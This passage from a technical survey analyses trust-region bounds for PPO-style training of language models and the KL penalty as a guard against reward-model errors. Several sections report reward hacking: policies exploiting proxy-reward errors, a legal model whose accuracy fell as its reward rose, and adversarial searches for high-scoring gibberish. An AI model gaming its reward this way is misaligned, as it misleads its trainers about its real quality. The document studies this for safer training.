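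The size of the mistake depends on $\epsilon$, the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context. Under $\mu$ itself the average advantage is zero, and no advantage exceeds 1, so $g_t$ cannot exceed $2\epsilon$ in size. At each token, the two policies have a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of parting ways, so by position $t$ their context distributions differ by at most $(t-1)\epsilon$ in total variation. Swapping one set of contexts for the other therefore changes term $t$ of the sum by at most $2 \cdot 2\epsilon \cdot (t-1)\epsilon$. Adding up the terms gives

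$$\big\lvert J_R(\pi) - J_R(\mu) - L(\pi) \big\rvert \le 2T(T-1)\,\epsilon^2.$$

The new policy is certain to be better than the old one if $L(\pi)$ exceeds the right-hand side. The error bound shrinks with the square of $\epsilon$, while $L$ shrinks only in proportion to it, so a small enough step in a good direction always passes. If every update passed, the expected reward would never fall during training. (For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit on $g_t$ can be $\epsilon$ instead of $2\epsilon$, which would halve this bound and the published ones below.)

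### What PPO kept and what it dropped

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), published in 2015, turned the theorem into an algorithm. It maximizes the surrogate while keeping the new policy within a set divergence of the old one, called the trust region. The theorem requires a limit on the largest divergence in any context, but TRPO's practical version limits the average KL divergence over the sampled contexts, because nobody can check the maximum over all contexts.

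Proximal policy optimization (PPO), published in 2017, is simpler and became the standard algorithm for language models. For each sampled token with estimated advantage $\hat A_t$, it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon_c,\, 1+\epsilon_c)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where the clip width $\epsilon_c$ is often 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was under the old policy, it contributes no further gradient. GRPO uses the same clipping and differs in how it estimates advantages.

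PPO kept the surrogate and the aim of staying close to the old policy, but it dropped the divergence constraint and so lost the improvement guarantee. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio further outside the clipping range, but it does not pull the ratio back. Updates for other tokens can also move the ratio, since all tokens share the model's parameters.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO also measures closeness by the wrong quantity. The total variation in a context is half the average of $\lvert\rho_t-1\rvert$ over all possible next tokens, but PPO uses only the ratio of the sampled token. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although hardly any probability has moved. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81 and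 PPO does not clip it, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens.

Such doubts predate PPO's use in language models. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) and *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reported similar problems with exploration in ordinary reinforcement learning and proposed clipping that adapts to the KL divergence. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from 2019 to 2021 to support the claim that the sampled ratio is a noisy measure of divergence.

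### Why the classical bound fails for long responses

TRPO's original analysis covers tasks without a fixed end, where a reward $k$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Its error bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in place of the squared length. Language model training does not discount rewards, because the reward usually arrives only when the response is complete. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at the end of a 4,096-token response would be multiplied by about $10^{-18}$ at the first token.

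Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that TRPO's permitted step shrinks to zero without discounting. The radius of its trust region is $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, which is 0.0013 at $\gamma=0.99$ and zero at $\gamma=1$, where the region contains only the old policy. The finite-length bound derived above still permits a positive step at $\gamma=1$, because responses have a maximum length.

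That step is tiny, however. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the bound in terms of $\delta$, the largest per-token KL in any context. Pinsker's inequality gives $\epsilon^2 \le \delta/2$, so the error is at most $T(T-1)\,\delta$. For 4,096 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.0001, the bound is about 1,677. The expected reward cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is more than a thousand times too large to be informative.

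The surrogate cannot exceed $T\epsilon$, so the bound can certify a gain only if $T\epsilon > 2T(T-1)\epsilon^2$. The step must therefore be small enough to keep $\epsilon$ below $1/(2(T-1))$, which is 0.00012 at 4,096 tokens. A limit on KL guarantees an $\epsilon$ this small only if the limit is below about 0.00000003, some 3,000 times tighter than the already strict value in the example.

### Tighter bounds that are still vacuous

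Li, Liu and colleagues improve the weakest step of the proof, the claim that the contexts drift apart in proportion to the number of tokens. KL adds up over tokens, so the KL between the two context distributions at position $t$ is at most $(t-1)\delta$. Applying Pinsker's inequality once to this sum limits their total variation to $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$, which grows only with the square root of the position. The contexts also cannot differ by more than the complete responses do, so a measured divergence between complete responses limits the drift at every position.

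The table shows the bounds that Li, Liu and colleagues calculate for 4,096 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.0001.

| Limit on the drift of contexts | Growth with length | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to position | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Proportional to position, but at most 1 | $T$ | 113.8 |
| Square root of position | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Whole-response KL of 0.01 | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Whole-response total variation of 0.05, and per-token total variation of at most 0.005 | $T$ | 4.1 |

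Although 4.1 is 409 times smaller than 1,677, it is still more than four times the largest possible change in expected reward. The paper nonetheless describes the result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of this kind for long responses. The inputs in the last row imply a much tighter limit, because if the two policies' response distributions differ by 0.05 in total variation, the average of a reward between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 0.05. The surrogate would therefore have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 before the theorem could guarantee any improvement, even though the actual improvement can be at most 0.05.

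The paper's experiments are further still from the guarantee. They use a threshold of 0.05 for the per-token KL, 500 times looser than the value in the table. At that threshold and 4,096 tokens, the context distributions may be completely different after about 40 tokens, so the drift reaches its maximum of 1 and the $T^{3/2}$ formula no longer applies. The bound underlying it gives

$$4\sqrt{\tfrac{\delta}{2}}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\Big(1,\sqrt{\tfrac{(t-1)\delta}{2}}\Big) \approx 2{,}580.$$

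For this bound to fall below 1 at the same length, the threshold would have to be about 0.0000029, or 17,000 times smaller than the one in the experiments.

### Why these proofs need the largest divergence

The bounds in the table all depend on the largest divergence in any context. Li, Liu and colleagues show that limiting the average divergence does not limit this maximum. Suppose the policies agree everywhere except in one context, where their KL is 1, and the old policy reaches that context with probability $p$. The KL between complete responses is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum remains 1.

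In this example, if the policies differ only in a context that responses reach with probability $p$, the expected reward can change by at most $p$ and the surrogate can be wrong by at most $2p$. A small average divergence therefore limits the harm an update can do, but it doesn't make the surrogate's predicted gain trustworthy.

A bound from Qi and colleagues makes this concrete. Let $\bar D$ be the total variation at each token, summed over the response and averaged over the old policy's responses. They prove that

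$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\mu) \ge L(\pi) - 4\bar D.$$

This inequality avoids the $T^2$ and the maximum, and they describe it as better suited to long responses. It is a valid limit on how much an update can hurt, but it can never guarantee an improvement. The average of $\lvert\rho_t-1\rvert$ is twice the total variation, so the surrogate is at most $2\bar D$, and the right-hand side is at most $-2\bar D$ for every pair of policies.

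PPO's clipping does not control the maximum either. It never clips a token with a negative advantage and a ratio far above 1. This makes sense when the new policy has made a bad token more likely, since training should then lower that token's probability. But when the ratio is large for some other reason, the resulting large gradient does harm. Dropping such tokens from the loss prevents that gradient but does not bring the two policies closer together, so the theorem's premise is still false.

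### When sampling and training software disagree

In language model training, ratios are often wrong before the first update. Developers generate responses with fast inference programs such as vLLM and compute gradients with separate training programs such as PyTorch FSDP. These programs add numbers in different orders and at different precision, so rounding errors lead them to compute slightly different token probabilities. The two programs therefore implement different policies even with identical parameters.

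The sampling and training programs can assign very different probabilities to the same token in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding error can change which subnetworks are chosen. A token with probability 0.001 in the sampling program and 0.9 in the training program has a ratio of 900, and PPO multiplies the gradient by that number if the advantage is negative. Systems that run sampling and training in parallel add another source of disagreement, because the sampling program uses parameters that are some steps out of date.

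The classical argument starts from the fact that the surrogate's gradient is exact when the two policies are equal. Mismatched software undermines this argument because it means the policies are never equal.

Many open-source programs hide the problem by recomputing the old policy's token probabilities with the training software and measuring the ratio against those, so the ratio starts at exactly 1. But the theorem concerns the distance from the policy that generated the responses, which is the sampling program's version of the old policy, not the training software's. When Qi and colleagues took a stable training run and changed only the reference probabilities to the recomputed ones, the mismatch grew until performance collapsed. Using the sampling program's own probabilities also cuts training costs by about 25%, because it avoids the recomputation.

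### Masking as a test of the premise

Li, Liu and colleagues propose trust region masking (TRM), which excludes a whole response from the gradient if the KL divergence between the sampling and training policies exceeds a threshold $\delta$ at any token. TRM computes this divergence exactly at every token, over the full vocabulary.

Masking cannot restore the guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem assumes that the KL stays below $\delta$ in every context that responses can reach. When this assumption holds, the mask discards nothing, so any discarded response shows that the assumption is false and the bound does not apply. Masking does test the assumption on every batch, which few alignment methods do.

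Li, Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of accepted responses and keeping it above 70%. This is far too lenient as a test of the theorem's premise that no response violates the threshold, since a single rejection disproves it. Even 500 acceptances with no rejections would not prove the premise, because up to 0.6% of responses could still plausibly violate the threshold.

The paper also offers a guarantee that does not require the premise. Let $r$ be the share of discarded responses, $D$ the total variation between the two policies' complete responses, $L_{\mathrm{m}}$ the surrogate computed on accepted responses only, and $B$ a limit on its error there. Then

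$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\mu) \ge L_{\mathrm{m}}(\pi) - B - r - D.$$

Like the inequality with $\bar D$, this one cannot guarantee a gain. The true change in reward on accepted responses is at most $D$, so $L_{\mathrm{m}}$ is at most $D + B$, and the right-hand side is at most $-r$.

Masking whole responses also favors short ones, because a long response has more tokens that might violate the threshold. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the mask accepts 95% of 500-token responses, 66% of 4,096-token responses and 19% of 16,384-token responses. The model then learns mostly from short answers, which is a problem for reasoning tasks where correct solutions tend to be long. The paper proposes variants that average over tokens to avoid this.

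### What stabilized training in experiments

Li, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, using vLLM for sampling and PyTorch FSDP for training, and tracked the gap between the two programs' probabilities for the same responses. PPO's clipping widened the gap and lowered scores compared with weighting each token by its ratio without clipping. TRM with a maximum KL of 0.05 kept the gap small and the scores rising. A version that discards a response if its average per-token KL exceeds 0.001 did the same, although that average does not appear in the theorem. When the thresholds were doubled, each version failed alone, but the two together worked.

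Mao and colleagues later compared both versions with other methods on four Qwen3 models. Their method, CPPO, limits the change at each token more strictly near the start of a response, and tightens the limit further when earlier tokens have drifted. DPPO, by Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's design but blocks an update when the estimated total variation or KL in that context is too high, regardless of the sampled token's ratio. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three years of a US mathematics competition, at each method's best checkpoint.

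| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| TRM, maximum KL | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM, average KL | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

On all four models, the version of TRM that tests the theorem's premise did worse than the version that tests an average. On the largest, a mixture-of-experts model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, the version that tests the premise scored about half as much as plain GRPO. If the guarantee were the reason for stable training, this version should have done better than the one that tests an average. The length bias of the maximum is one plausible explanation, since the largest model had the longest responses.

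Qi and colleagues come closest to isolating the cause of instability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Methods without any trust region collapsed, even at the very low learning rates usual for language models. The researchers then looked for the weakest restriction that would prevent the collapse. The weakest they found blocks an update only if the advantage is negative and the sampled token's probability has already fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates prevented the collapse, although they made up at most 0.5% of the total. A cutoff of 0.8 was too weak to prevent it.

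A fall of 0.5 in one token's probability is enormous by the theorem's standards. If the total variation could be 0.5 in every context, the classical bound at 8,000 tokens would be about 32 million. The rule does not guarantee even that 0.5 limit, because it ignores tokens with positive advantages. These runs became stable because they left out a few destructive updates, in which training kept suppressing tokens that had been likely under the model. Qi and colleagues suggest that such updates damage the model's knowledge.

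The thresholds in the full-scale experiments are also far too loose to guarantee improvement. DPPO allows a total variation of 0.2 per token in most of its large runs, which makes the classical bound about 21 million at the maximum response length of 16,384 tokens. Mao and colleagues prove a tighter bound for CPPO by replacing one of the two factors of $\epsilon$ with a limit on the average drift of each prefix. With their settings for the 1.7B model, this bound is one eighth of the bound for a uniform threshold, but still about 360,000 at 8,000 tokens. Neither method enforces its limit, because blocking a gradient does not stop other updates from changing the same probabilities.

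The theory was still useful for identifying which quantities matter. The performance difference identity suggests staying close to the policy that generated the samples, and the experiment with recomputed probabilities supports this. The error bound also implies that changes early in a response matter more, because they affect more of the later contexts. When Mao and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling CPPO's position-dependent thresholds within each response, scores fell.

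Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) address context drift directly in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*. They observe that during GRPO training the ratios of single tokens remain fairly steady along a response, while the cumulative ratio for all tokens so far moves further from 1. The exact correction multiplies each token's gradient by this cumulative ratio, but its variance grows exponentially with length. Their method, TAPO, therefore replaces the product of the ratios with their geometric mean. On Qwen3-8B-Base and other models, it improved on GRPO's average scores by up to 48% in mathematics and 12% in programming, and it trained stably where GRPO collapsed.

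However, the geometric mean differs from the quantity in the derivation. If 500 tokens each become 1% more likely, the exact correction is the factor of 145 from the earlier example, while the geometric mean is only 1.01. TAPO's gradient is therefore biased, and the theorem that motivates the method does not apply to it.

TAPO and CPPO also limit different quantities, so their limits need not conflict even though they change in opposite directions with position. CPPO limits the change at a single token, and its limit is looser for later tokens. TAPO limits an average over the whole prefix, which naturally varies less as the prefix gets longer, and its clipping range narrows with position. Even if that average must stay within a range proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the logarithm of the cumulative ratio can still grow as $\sqrt{t}$.

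Even a valid certificate guarantees improvement only in the reward that the program computes. Qi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct against a learned reward model. After 150 steps of DPPO, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of answers to general instructions, had risen from 59% to 81%. By step 450 the learned reward had risen from 51 to 70, but these later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. A trust region keeps each policy close to the previous one, but several hundred small steps can still lead far from the model whose answers the annotators compared. The KL penalty to a fixed reference policy is meant to limit that total distance.

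## The KL penalty as protection against reward errors

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference, and developers hope this limits the damage from errors in the reward model. Whether this works depends on how large the rarest errors are and whether they favor bad responses.

### The bound for sub-Gaussian errors

Let $e(y)$ again be the reward model's error, and $\bar e$ its mean under the reference policy. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale $s$ if, for every number $\lambda$,

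$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda (e(y)-\bar e)}\big] \le \frac{\lambda^2 s^2}{2}.$$

A normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ satisfies this with equality, so the premise is roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. In that case, every policy satisfies

$$\big\lvert \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \bar e \big\rvert \le s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

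Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applies this inequality to rewards, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof of one direction. For any function $f$, the mean of $f$ under $\pi$ is at most the KL divergence plus $\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{f}]$. Setting $f = \lambda(e-\bar e)$ and dividing by $\lambda > 0$ gives

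$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \bar e \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda s^2}{2},$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/s$, where it equals the bound. The same argument with $-e$ gives the other direction.

At 10 nats, the bound permits the mean error to shift by about $4.5s$, and the actual shift can be nearly that large. A policy that produces only one in 22,000 of the reference policy's responses, selected by any criterion, is 10 nats away. If the errors are normal and the selected responses are the most overrated ones, their mean error is about $4.1s$.

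Developers usually set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ rather than the distance from the reference policy. If the proxy rewards under the reference policy are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the reference. If $\beta = \sigma/10$, the distance is 50 nats and the bound on the error is $10s$.

The scale $s$ can also be much larger than the standard deviation that developers would measure. In the two-response case from the first section, one response has probability 0.001, and the reward model overrates it by 10. The standard deviation of the reward model's error is 0.32, but the smallest valid $s$ is 2.7. At the new policy's distance of 2.8 nats, the bound with the correct $s$ is 6.3, and the actual shift is 5.0. Using the standard deviation in place of $s$ would give a false bound of 0.74.

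### Heavy-tailed errors

Mroueh also gives a version for somewhat heavier tails, which adds a term proportional to the KL divergence itself. No bound of this kind exists for heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, proves this for a proxy reward $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the error.

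By the paper's first theorem, any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean can be changed so that its mean exceeds any target $M$ while its KL divergence from the original stays below any $\epsilon > 0$. The proof moves a probability of $c/t$ to values above a high threshold $t$, which raises the mean by about $c$ or more. The resulting KL divergence is at most about $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those values increases. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

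For example, suppose that the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for $t \ge 1$, and let $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$. The new policy exceeds the threshold with probability 0.001, instead of one in 100 million. This must raise the mean by about 10 or more, and in fact raises it by 20, because rewards above this threshold average 20,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. With a threshold of one million, the gain is the same and the KL falls to 0.00015 nats. (The chi-squared divergence is about 100 in both cases.)

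The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over responses can be produced by some choice of next-token probabilities, so a policy with these properties exists.

If the true utility is light-tailed, its mean cannot move far when the KL is close to zero, so the extra proxy reward must come from errors. In the limit, the policy's proxy reward is unlimited, but its true utility is no higher than the reference policy's. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

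The theorem shows that certain policies exist, but training may not find them. In the example, reinforcement learning would have to sample a response that appears once in 100 million attempts before it could reinforce that response. Choosing the best of 100 sampled responses is a simpler way to optimize a reward. Here it raises the mean reward by about 16 with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, hundreds of times that of the policy in the proof.

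The KL-penalized problem has no optimal policy here either, at any $\beta$. The usual solution multiplies each probability by $\exp(U/\beta)$, and the average of that factor is infinite when the reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think that training on this objective would more likely increase both the reward and the KL than drive the KL to zero, so real improvement remains possible.

They are more worried about systems that cap the KL or adjust $\beta$ to hold it at a target. Suppose a policy can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. Once extreme exploits supply most of the reward, making them rarer reduces the reward a lot, while letting ordinary quality slip reduces it only a little. The policy can therefore give up quality and make its exploits more extreme within the same KL limit.

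### Light tails help only if errors are independent of quality

The paper also proves that if $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The result depends mainly on independence. The factor $\exp(U/\beta)$ is the product of $\exp(V/\beta)$ and $\exp(X/\beta)$, so when $V$ and $X$ are independent, the optimal policy favors useful responses exactly as strongly as if the reward model were perfect. It also favors overrated responses, but these are no less useful on average than others.

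If the true utility $V$ and the reward error $X$ are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, then the best policy at 10 nats of KL divergence gains 6.3 in proxy reward. Half of this gain is error, so the policy does improve, but by only half as much as the proxy reward indicates.

The theorem requires tails that fall faster than every exponential. This is slightly stronger than the paper's definition of light tails, which includes exponential ones. If the probability that the error $X$ exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the average of $\exp(X/\beta)$ is infinite for $\beta \le 1$, so no optimal policy exists at those values. A companion theorem about choosing a random response whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold uses the stronger condition.

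Independence is harder to defend, because a reward model's errors come from the same features that affect quality, such as length, confidence and style. Lambert's example is models that learn to write verbose, confident answers, which score well without being more helpful. Suppose utility and error are both normally distributed, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with utility. Optimizing the proxy then reduces utility from the start, by about 0.55 at a KL divergence of 10 nats, although both distributions are light-tailed.

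It is not enough for the reward model to be right on average at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a counterexample in which utility is normal with standard deviation 1. The errors are zero for very good and very bad responses, but for utilities between −1 and 1 they are normal with variance 4 and mean zero. Almost all responses with extreme proxy rewards then come from the middle group, where noise can produce high scores. As the threshold rises, the mean utility of the selected responses approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but selection favors the upper end of the middle group.)

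### Tests of the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a real reference policy produces.

The researchers compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions. They also computed the Hill estimator, which measures how far, on a logarithmic scale, the largest values exceed a cutoff. For a power-law tail, the estimate should settle near a constant as the cutoff rises. Pythia's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for Llama's text looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's rewards for random tokens had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but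 the tests did not show what kind of tail it was.

These distributions are of rewards rather than errors, but the paper argues that light-tailed rewards strongly suggest light-tailed errors, since otherwise heavy tails in utility and error would have to cancel. The sample size is a bigger limitation. If the reference policy produces some kind of exploit once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 16,000 has an 85% chance of containing none. Yet a policy could produce that exploit in a tenth of its responses with a KL divergence of only 0.83 nats from the reference policy.

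To look further into the tail, the researchers searched for high-reward sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an adversarial-prompt search method that repeatedly swaps tokens to increase a score. The best sequence after 1,000 iterations had a reward of 2.24, but Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise sampled from Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. Given the stated base reward of 0.33, its mean reward would rise by only 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, which would be right if the base reward were −0.33.) At the same KL divergence, a policy could produce only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's responses.

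The search therefore found no exploit that keeps the KL divergence low. However, the divergence is high mostly because the sequence is gibberish that Llama would almost never write. A fluent exploit with a reference probability of one in a million would produce a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats if the policy used it every time, and 0.08 nats if the policy used it 1% of the time.

Direct tests of this premise are still rare. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) create heavy tails artificially by applying a power transformation to the rewards or adding noise. In these experiments, penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family that puts more weight on large density ratios than KL does, kept the proxy closer to a stronger reward model. The results show how a KL penalty would perform if rewards had such tails,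 but not whether real rewards have them.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies the Hill estimator to each prompt separately to decide how aggressively to select among sampled responses. Its proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator measures how many responses score close to 1, but not whether those high scores are errors. The paper notes that the estimate becomes biased if the cutoff is low enough to include ordinary responses.

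### Bounded rewards

The negative theorem requires a heavy-tailed reward, and real rewards cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A reward model with a limited context length can take only finitely many texts as input, so its scores have a maximum, though nobody knows what it is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges this and treats a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. Mroueh considers it unrealistic to assume a bounded reward, because the final layer of most reward models can output any number.

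Restricting rewards to a known range does rule out the limit case. A quantity in an interval of length $B$ is sub-Gaussian with a scale of at most $B/2$. If developers clip rewards to between −5 and 5, the mean reward can shift by at most 0.71 at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, so a policy cannot exploit errors for a large gain while staying that close to the reference policy. At 10 nats the bound is 22, which adds no constraint because the mean can never shift by more than 10. Clipping limits the size of each error, but at realistic KL divergences a policy can still make the largest possible error in almost every response.

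Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose actual profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, it would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard measurements of overoptimization in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and plotted the gold and proxy rewards against KL. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of KL and then declined.

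The sub-Gaussian bound allows the initial square-root growth, since it applies to rewards as well as errors. The decline is harder to explain with light tails alone. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and utility, because independent light-tailed errors should not reduce utility at all. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

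More recent experiments reproduce the pattern. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on a proxy that agreed with a held-out gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. They recorded the KL distance but did not penalize it. These are the reward gains when each method's gold reward peaked, averaged over five runs.

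| Method | Gold gain | Proxy gain | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |

Under the sub-Gaussian bound, the error can shift by up to $7.4s$ and $8.8s$ at these distances. The bound could have guaranteed an improvement only if $s$ was below 0.32, because above that the possible error exceeds the whole proxy gain. The measured gaps between the two rewards imply that $s$ was at least 0.17, if the gold model counts as the truth and the two scales are comparable. A guarantee was therefore possible in principle, but only if $s$ was known to within a factor of two.

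Wang and colleagues also use the same variational formula to prove a bound on the mean absolute error. The bound includes an unknown term, the average of an exponential of the error under the reference policy. They treat this term as a constant and use the measured KL to decide how much to distrust the proxy. This is a reasonable heuristic, but the bound can't be computed without knowing the constant.

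A KL limit that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output in models of three sizes. In the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the KL grew steadily without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model showed severe overoptimization at a similar KL. Well-tuned training with a KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference and remained stable.

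The logged KL can also understate how far a policy has moved from the reference. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.007 and the proxy reward improved, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. If 0.007 nats were the divergence between complete responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy from the reference policy to 6 percentage points. The logged figure is therefore probably an average per token, which would make the total about 3.6 nats for a 500-token response.

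By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. These features raised the proxy reward but came with worse answers, a kind of dependence that the positive theorem excludes.

### How much optimization the preference data can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how the useful distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons, any method's average gain in true reward is at most

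$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and a policy cannot do better than picking the best of those that fit the prompt. With $p = 1$, this term is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Using 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

This model excludes the way real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones, so its numbers are not limits on actual training. To test the predicted growth, the researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labeled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy, they selected the best of up to 8,192 responses, a KL distance of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward reached as the number of responses increased.

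The peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.99. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse, but $\log M$ fitted almost as well and, for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, slightly better. The data therefore support slow growth more clearly than they support the exact formula. The experiments also reweighted sampled responses to imitate KL-penalized training, with similar results, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

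### Training without a KL penalty

Most RLHF implementations still use the penalty, but many projects that train reasoning models do not. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning must move far from its starting point. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo as also omitting it, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large gains. The developers of Skywork-OR1 tested the penalty and found that it pulled the model back toward the reference until the model's score on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The main experiments of *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also omit the penalty.

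These projects can omit the penalty because they also change the reward. *DAPO* replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. A learned reward model is accurate near its training data, so its users need to limit how far the policy moves from that data. If a rule's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible response, its mean error is at most $\varepsilon$ under every policy, regardless of the KL.

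With a correct checker, the policy also gains no reward by moving further from the reference model once it solves every problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time can reach a perfect reward at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, by producing only its successful responses. A learned reward has no such stopping point, because an even stranger response may always score higher.

Simple checkers still make mistakes. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* compares the text of the final answer with the reference answer, which can reject a correct answer written in different notation. DAPO reduces this problem by rewriting its questions so that every answer is an integer. Neither checker examines the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns full reward. If the target objective is sound reasoning rather than correct answers, the reward error on a lucky guess is large, and nothing in the training limits how often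 such guesses occur.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty stabilized long training runs and reduced overfitting to spurious reward signals. The paper suggests that the arguments against the penalty apply mainly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. The runs also required periodic updates to the reference policy, because the penalty otherwise came to dominate the loss.

Most runs without a KL penalty still use PPO-style clipping, but it restricts single updates rather than the total distance from the reference. Reinforcement learning may also stay fairly close to the reference without a penalty. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which training on the model's own samples led to solutions with a smaller KL than fine-tuning on outside examples. This happens because such training can reinforce only responses that the model already produces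 with some probability. However, this tendency doesn't guarantee any numerical limit on the distance, and in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GRPO still moved 39 nats by the time its gold reward peaked.

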